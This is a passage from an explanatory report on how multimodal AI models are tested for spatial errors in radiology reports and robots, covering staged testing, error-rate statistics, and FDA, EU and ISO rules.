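Both calculations assume independent trials. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) follows a common practice of treating every run as independent, with an operator resetting and randomising the scene before each one. Resetting and randomising the scene helps, but if all the runs take place in one laboratory, the walls, lighting and camera mounts may stay the same. For example,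 tests in a room without glass would not show that a robot cannot see it.

The number of scenes can matter more than the number of runs. TouchSafeBench has 2,940 simulated runs in 49 scenes, 60 per scene. Suppose a robot completed all of them without a collision. If the runs were independent, its collision rate would be below about 0.1% per run. If the scene alone decided whether it crashed, the tester would have only 49 observations, and the robot might still crash in up to 3/49, or about 6%, of scenes.

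Most cases lie somewhere in between. A standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs per room and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same room. With ρ at 0.1, the 2,940 runs are worth about 426 independent ones, and the limit is 0.7%. The same problem affects scans if a test includes many slices from each patient.

### Stages of testing

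Each stage of testing can reveal errors that earlier stages miss. The first five rows of the table cover scans, and the last three cover robots.

| Stage | Spatial errors it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test at outside sites | Wrong sides and locations with other scanners and display conventions | Faults in the live connection to a hospital's systems |
| Silent trial | Errors caused by live file formats, labels and orientation | How radiologists respond to the errors |
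| Reader study with wrong outputs | Wrong sides that radiologists fail to notice | How often the model makes such errors |
| Supervised pilot | Wrong sides that radiologists correct in normal work | Errors that nobody notices |
| Monitoring | A rise in errors after a change of scanner, software or patients | Rare errors at a small hospital |
| Simulation | Collisions and wrong targets in many layouts | Glass, reflections and contact that the simulator copies badly |
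| Hardware in a closed area | Errors in real camera images, depth and grasping | Unpredictable behaviour by people |
| Supervised operation | Near misses and wrong objects in a real workplace | Very rare collisions |

#### Scans

*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) describes a retrospective test of MAIRA-X, a model trained on Mayo Clinic X-rays. The researchers also used a public dataset from elsewhere, and scored the placement of tubes and lines separately from their type. Nine radiologists judged 97.4% of sentences in the AI reports acceptable, compared with 97.8% in the original reports. If each report had ten sentences and the unacceptable ones were distributed at random, about 23% of AI reports and 20% of original reports would contain at least one. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* found that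 accuracy varied between centres, so good results at one outside hospital may not hold at another.

In a silent trial, the model runs on live patient data, but nobody treating those patients sees its output. *STEP* (2026) requires the model to stay fixed during the trial and cites a review that found 75 such evaluations in 16 countries. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reports that there are still no formal guidelines for these trials.

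Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, ran a silent trial on 97,651 X-rays from a 12-hospital system. Their software used AI-drafted reports to flag unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention. It flagged 78 X-rays, of which 56 showed a collapsed lung. Only 33 X-rays in the whole trial met the full criteria for an alert, and the software caught 24 of them, or 73%. Although the trial covered almost 100,000 X-rays, it included so few of these cases that the true figure could be anywhere from about 54% to 87%. Radiologists had described eight of the nine missed cases as small, suspected or uncertain. These results cover only whether a collapsed lung was present, but a silent trial can also check whether each draft names the same side as the signed report.

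Some failures may appear only on live data. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that used ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a kidney that needs surgery above one that does not, fell from 0.90 on stored images to 0.50 on new ones, no better than guessing. Adjusting for changes in the patients' ages and in which kidney was affected barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The stored images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting them raised the score to about 0.85.

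The next stage is to measure how many errors people catch. Kim and colleagues showed nine readers brain scans with and without marks from aneurysm detection software, some of them false. Inexperienced readers rated scans with no aneurysm as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and in 7 of 30 with the false marks. For very experienced readers, the figure was 19 of 30 in both cases. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a hospital cannot use its senior radiologists' results to predict how trainees will respond.

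A test that includes only correct AI outputs cannot measure how incorrect ones affect the radiologists who read them. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* acknowledges this limitation in its own design and calls for studies with selected AI errors. A study using draft reports with left and right deliberately swapped would need many radiologists as well as many drafts, because 100 drafts read by one radiologist would mostly show how that person responds to errors.

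Huang and colleagues also ran a supervised pilot, in which radiologists edited and signed AI drafts for 11,980 X-rays. The average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds, and peers who reviewed 800 reports without knowing which were AI-assisted found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections or other notes to 17 of the AI-assisted reports, compared with 16 in an equal number of reports from before the pilot.

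This is encouraging, but the error rate may still have changed. The counts are so small that the true rate of such additions could have halved or doubled. They also include only problems that somebody noticed, and many side errors go uncorrected.

After deployment, software can keep checking radiology reports for left-right errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a comparison on 898 reports that a commercial program had flagged. Only 36% of the flags were correct. A generative AI prototype classified 97.4% of the reports correctly from the text alone and 98.3% when it also used the images. Because the comparison covered only flagged reports, it cannot show how many errors both programs missed. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models in routine practice.

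#### Robots

TouchSafeBench is a recent example of the simulation stage. The models tested on it scored poorly on collisions, which would justify stopping before hardware trials. A good score would need confirmation on real hardware. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones and still get a valid confidence interval. A simple way is to run some of the same set-ups both in simulation and on the real robot, then correct the simulated success rate by the average difference. If a robot succeeds in 96% of 10,000 simulated runs but does 6 points worse in reality on 100 matched set-ups, the corrected estimate is 90%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 real trials, so more simulation would hardly reduce it.

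*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes RoboArena, which compared robot controllers in pairs over more than 600 real-world episodes at seven institutions. The evaluators did not know which controller was which. Using several institutions makes the results less dependent on any one room or operator. But the comparisons measure which controller is better, not whether either is safe. Even 600 independent runs without a collision would only show, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate is below about 0.5% per run.

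The definition of success also has to stay the same across tests. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that one grasping study required the robot to hold an object for 20 seconds, while another required half a second. For spatial errors, testers should keep separate counts of contact with people, contact with furniture, near misses and selection of the wrong object.

Published results from supervised trials of multimodal models in real workplaces are hard to find. Such trials should log each time the supervisor stops the robot and the model's output at that moment, because an attentive supervisor could otherwise make a dangerous robot look safe.

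### Setting an acceptable error rate

The acceptable rate depends on severity and on how many errors people catch. Let L be the highest acceptable rate of errors that get past everyone, and m the share that people or other safeguards miss. The model's own error rate e must then satisfy

e ≤ L / m,

and by the rule of three, showing this takes about 3m/L cases without an error. The values of L and m in the table are illustrative.

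| Error | L | m | Highest acceptable e | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong side for a finding that needs surgery, careful readers | 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| The same, with more trusting readers | 1 in 100,000 | 60% | 1 in 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Wrong side for a harmless old scar | 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 1 in 600 | 1,800 |
| Robot strikes a person, no other safeguard | 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
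| The same, with a scanner that fails to stop 1% of collisions | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

An independent scanner cuts the testing that the model needs by a factor of 100, although evidence is then needed that the scanner itself works. Stronger automation bias increases the testing needed. For scans, producing enough drafts need not be an obstacle, since 180,000 would take about five days at Mosaic's reported rate of more than 37,000 a day. Checking the side stated in each draft against the scan is harder. Preferably, someone who has not seen the draft would identify the side from the scan.

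The value of m should come from a reader study. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors that researchers had planted in reports, and less senior doctors caught 80.0%. This would put m between 11% and 20%. But the planted errors included omissions and spelling mistakes as well as wrong-side errors, and doctors are probably more alert in an error-detection test than in routine work.

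Testers should also have clinicians judge how severe each error is. In *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted errors in radiology reports, intending all of them to be clinically significant, but the radiologists who reviewed the reports judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant. They found more errors in abdominal reports than in chest reports (841 against 741) but fewer significant ones (198 against 262), so a simple error count would have made the abdominal reports wrongly appear worse.

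A cautious tester might use the upper limit for both e and m. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that multiplying such limits gives a more pessimistic result than the stated confidence level implies. This may be acceptable for a single safety decision, but it can distort a comparison between two products if the tester estimates their risks in different ways.

### Testing again after an update

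All of these limits apply to the version that the testers used. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an update to a model that drafts radiology reports. It cites an independent study in which every radiologist chose the model most often, but that study tested version 1. Version 1.5 has the same overall design with changes to the training, so it may well be better, but it could still make errors on different patients than version 1 did.

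A sensible first step after a model update is to run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare their answers. If the reported side (left or right) is the same in all of 3,000 independent cases, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that the update changes it in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 cases. If it differs in 60, radiologists can review those 60 instead of repeating the whole test. Suppose the new version corrects 40 errors and introduces 20. It is better on average, but a hospital should not install it if most of the 20 new errors are in patients with a transplanted kidney.

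Changes outside the model can matter just as much. The kidney ultrasound model failed because of a different file format, and a new scanner or prompt could cause a similar failure. A robot needs new tests after someone moves a camera or fits a longer gripper. *Physical AI* adds that changing how often the controller acts, or how many past images it receives, changes the system being tested.

Which stages to repeat should depend on the type of change. A new file format calls for another silent trial. An update that makes the drafts more fluent calls for another reader study even if accuracy stays the same, because radiologists may become more willing to sign incorrect drafts. Routine monitoring could take months to reveal a problem. A hospital that drafts 100 reports a day, with the wrong side named in 1 of every 1,000, would expect about nine of these errors in three months, and would need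 roughly that long to notice that an update had doubled the rate.

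## What do regulators and safety standards require?

The main rules for medical software and robots require developers to show that a product is safe and works for its intended use. They do not specify tests of whether a multimodal model can tell left from right, separate an object from its background or respond correctly to a mirrored image. A regulator can ask for evidence of these abilities, but a developer might satisfy the general requirements without it. As of December 2026, the FDA is not known to have authorised any multimodal model to write radiology reports.

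### US rules for software that reads scans

In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final guidance on this exemption. The software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
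3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

A model that reads scans fails the first condition, so it remains a device even if its output is well explained. FDA's examples of image analysis include locating a suspected nodule (full text transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026). An ordinary photograph also counts as a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical purpose.

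FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules on software that uses only a radiologist's written findings to draft a summary with a diagnostic recommendation, provided the recommendation follows clinical guidelines and a professional finalises the text. The rules apply if the software also analyses the image to produce the findings. In Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, the radiology AI researcher Bill Lotter expects the guidance to have little effect on traditional radiology AI because it analyses images. But a language model that never receives an image could still change "left" to "right" while rewriting a report, and FDA might never review the model.

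For AI that does count as a device, the broadest guidance is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft that covers data, validation and monitoring. In early 2026, FDA still had the final version on its "B-list" of lower-priority guidance documents. The draft calls for evidence that a device benefits relevant groups of patients similarly. Its examples are race, ethnicity, sex and age, and they don't include unusual anatomy. However, FDA intends to choose tests according to each device's risks, so a reviewer could still ask for results on mirrored scans or on patients with transplanted kidneys.

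Ordinary performance testing covers some spatial errors when a device outputs a location. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a detector that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. If testers count a mark in the wrong lung as a miss, the accuracy figure includes that error. For a model that writes reports, a test that checks only for the right disease would not detect that the report names the wrong lung.

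FDA also issued final guidance on planned updates in August 2025, according to the National Law Review. A developer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" describing the changes it plans to make and how it will test them. If FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission each time. A plan for a report-drafting model could require the developer to check whether drafts from the old and new versions place findings on the same side of the body, but only if the developer proposes this test or FDA asks for it.

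Some tools may face less review before sale in the future. The American College of Radiology (2026) commented on a petition to exempt radiology detection, diagnosis and triage software from premarket notification, the process through which FDA clears most such products. FDA would no longer check developers' test results for exempt tools before sale.

### What has FDA authorised?

FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but MedTech Dive reports that most do not use generative AI, the type that produces text or images. At least one, UpDoc, uses a language model. FDA cleared it in December 2025, and Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, under a clinician's supervision. Its clearance is not evidence that FDA would accept a general-purpose model for reading scans.

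None of the radiology report-drafting tools in a June 2026 news story had FDA authorisation, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). Hospitals were using them in research studies approved by ethics boards, and Hartford HealthCare planned to try Aidoc's First Read in emergency departments and intensive care units. Announcements since then, including *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, have concerned faster review, not permission to sell.

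Aidoc says First Read has the same architecture as its FDA-cleared tool for flagging urgent abdominal CT scans. This may make First Read easier to develop, but the clearance does not cover it. Flagging a scan for earlier review requires much less spatial information than reporting where each finding is.

By contrast, South Korea has approved M4CXR, and a2z-Drafter has European certification. Both are specialised products, so neither decision shows that a regulator has accepted a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra for this work.

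### Would FDA's new ideas for generative AI cover spatial errors?

In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change policy. FDA is considering placing each product on a grid according to how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Higher-risk products would need stronger evidence.

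Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) summarises ten areas that FDA might test before a product goes to patients. The summary doesn't mention images or position in any of them. Four could cover spatial errors if FDA extended them, and the last column of the table lists possible extensions.

| Area | What FDA's examples include | What a spatial version would add |
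|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, order of inputs | Mirrored, rotated and swapped images |
| Performance in subgroups | Demographics, dialects, accents | Reversed organs, transplants, different display conventions |
| Calibration | False confidence on contested or outdated information | False confidence about the side of a finding |
| Measurement | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values | Distance, size and volume on a scan |

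The robustness examples could even favour a model that ignores the image, such as LLaVA-Med-7B, because repeated runs and reworded questions would probably not change its answer.

After these tests, FDA would want evidence from more realistic settings. This could range from tests on stored patient data, to a silent trial, to a prospective study, though not every product would need a prospective study. The version that users receive would have to pass, not just the underlying model, so the tests should use the same file formats and prompts that hospitals will use.

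FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get clearance, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. This is a good argument for monitoring but a weaker one for testing less before sale. Counting complaints and corrections would miss many cases where a model names the wrong side of the body. Another of FDA's options is to have independent clinicians review a sample of outputs, but they would catch these errors only if they also checked the images.

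### European rules for medical AI

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by its intended purpose. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually in class IIa, or in a higher class if the decisions it informs could lead to serious harm or surgery. From class IIa up, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence. The manufacturer needs clinical evidence for the intended purpose, and the software must perform reliably and repeatably. The regulation does not specify a test of laterality or of behaviour on altered images.

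The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most medical AI that needs assessment by a notified body. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, postponed these duties. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the deadline is now December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as education and law enforcement, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The later date therefore applies to a product that reads scans. It could still change, because in December 2025 the European Commission separately proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where these duties do not apply directly.

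The EU AI Act's high-risk rules require developers to manage foreseeable risks, use sufficiently representative data, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Developers must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and the Act specifically mentions automation bias. These duties are broad enough to cover a report that names the wrong side of the body, but they don't specify how to test for that error. A representative sample could easily include no patients with reversed organs, so the data requirement alone would not ensure that anyone tests the system on them.

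Some products may also avoid the new duties for years. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that a system already on the market at the deadline is covered only if its design later changes substantially, and that the law does not define "substantial". Developers and regulators could reasonably disagree about whether retraining a report-drafting model qualifies. The Medical Device Regulation would apply either way.

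### Rules for robots

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation. The 2025 edition of Part 2 incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066's requirements for people and robots sharing a workspace, including how to calculate separation distance. The standard mainly covers safety functions such as stopping and limiting force, and includes no test of whether a robot can find an object by its position, such as the second vial from the left.

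Engineers rate the reliability of these safety functions in "performance levels". Level d, which is common for robots, means an average of fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule of three, showing this through operation alone would take about

3 / 0.000001 = 3,000,000 hours,

or about 342 years for one robot running without a break. Engineers therefore calculate the rate from the design and from data on component failures. This works well for relays and brakes, but a neural network can misjudge a scene while every component is working perfectly. A multimodal model cannot earn a performance level simply by running on reliable hardware.

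The standard for safety sensors, IEC 61496, comes closer to a test of perception. The manufacturer of a laser scanner has to show that the scanner detects test objects of a specified size and reflectivity, including very dark ones. Detecting these objects is a simple form of figure-ground discrimination, and the requirement is a useful precedent for similar tests of multimodal models.

ISO 10218 also leaves out many of the robots that might use these models. For example, a robot that performs ultrasound examinations would fall under medical device rules. The table lists documents that cover some of the other robots.

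| Document | What it covers | Main limitation here |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Protects people through conventional safety functions |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Sets no test for multimodal models |
| ISO 25785-1 | Robots that must balance actively, such as humanoids | Still under development in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions | A technical report, which describes methods but sets no requirements |

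Humanoid robots need their own standard partly because cutting their power, a safe response for many robot arms, could make them fall on someone. ISO and IEC have been working on ISO/IEC TS 22440, a more detailed specification for AI in safety functions.

#### The EU Machinery Regulation

On January 20, 2027, a new EU Machinery Regulation will replace the existing directive. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as well as machinery with such systems built in. The wording does not make clear whether this covers a network that learns during development but stays fixed once the robot is in use.

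The regulation also requires control systems with self-evolving behaviour or some autonomy to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. This is the closest it comes to a spatial requirement. A developer could meet much of it by setting fixed limits on where the arm can go, but the robot could still pick up the wrong vial within those limits.

Whether a model needs independent assessment depends on whether it performs a safety function. If the model chooses which object to grasp and a separate scanner stops the robot, the scanner performs the safety function. This arrangement makes sense for preventing collisions, but it may mean that nobody outside the company has to test whether the model chooses the right object.

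Sources disagree about how the AI Act will apply to machinery. White & Case and COBALT list it under the August 2028 deadline. But AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that negotiators exempted AI in machinery from regulation under both laws, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) treats machinery as a special case. Robot makers should prepare for the January 2027 date and get legal advice about the August 2028 deadline.

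### When a model is used for a purpose its maker does not claim

These rules depend heavily on what a product is for. Suppose a doctor uploads a CT slice to a general chat app and asks which kidney has the tumour. The developer can argue that the app is not a medical device if it does not promote the app for diagnosis. The doctor may still rely on the answer, even though no regulator has reviewed the model's ability to find a kidney.

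FDA considers the intended use of generative products harder to limit because they accept open-ended questions and can change over time, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). FDA also suggests in its discussion paper that an instruction to a patient is still an instruction even with "talk to your doctor" added. But the paper concerns medical devices, and a general chat app may not count as one.

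If a hospital or company adapts a general-purpose AI system for a high-risk use, the EU AI Act can treat it as the system's provider, with a provider's duties. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* adds that AI in a regulated product can be classified as high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, even if its stated purpose would not make it high-risk. These rules are useful for formal projects but hard to enforce when a doctor asks an AI system a single question on a phone.

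A company that builds a medical product on someone else's model may not know whether its test scans were in the model's training data, or when the developer will change the model. FDA has suggested a voluntary, confidential file in which the developer could describe the model's training data, its known failures in healthcare and plans for notifying customers of updates. FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this information. Even with a complete file, the company would still need to run spatial tests on the finished product.

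A company that combines a general-purpose model with a robot arm and sells the result is normally responsible for the whole machine. It cannot assume that the model's developer has tested the model near people. Yuan and colleagues' good results with GPT-6 Astra, for instance, came from tabletop tasks, not from a safety assessment of a finished product.

### Should regulators require spatial tests?

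Most of the public debate about FDA's paper concerns how much the agency should specify in general. FDA's advisory committee on digital health recommended that developers report error rates, the severity of errors, repeatability and the results of stress tests. The committee did not single out spatial perception in these recommendations, but a mirrored scan would be a natural stress test for a product that reports whether a finding is on the left or right.

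Industry and hospital groups emphasize existing rules more. CTA, a technology trade association, wants regulators to check first whether current oversight covers generative devices, and warns that rigid requirements could slow safety updates. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association wants the FDA to concentrate monitoring on higher-risk devices and align new requirements with existing ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports a grid based on independence and harm, but warns that a poorly designed framework could delay useful products.

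None of these groups argues specifically against a left-right test, but their general position has some merit. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, already requires manufacturers to identify and control foreseeable hazards. Naming the wrong side in a radiology report is clearly a foreseeable hazard, so a reviewer can object if the manufacturer has ignored it. A single compulsory test would suit some products badly. A tool that only flags enlarged hearts, for example, does not need to compare the positions of two kidneys. Developers could also train a model to pass a fixed test without making it better at anything else.

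Relying on general risk management is a weakness because the manufacturer usually proposes the tests. A company that never mirrors a scan will not find out that its model repeats the answer it gave for the original. This test is inexpensive, because the company can mirror scans it already has and calculate the new correct answers. The laser scanner standard shows that regulators and standards bodies can require a specific detection test without prescribing how the device works.

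Researchers could check whether reviewers already ask for this evidence by counting how many of the FDA's published summaries of cleared devices report left-right errors separately or include unusual anatomy. A new requirement would add little if most do, but if few do, it would be harder to argue that existing risk management is enough.

Requiring developers to report test results seems better than setting one pass mark for all products. A developer whose product names a side or location would publish its results on mirrored images and unusual anatomy, or explain why those tests do not apply. The acceptable error rate could then depend on the harm an error might do. Robot developers could report how often a model chooses the wrong object after the camera or layout changes, even when a separate scanner handles collisions.
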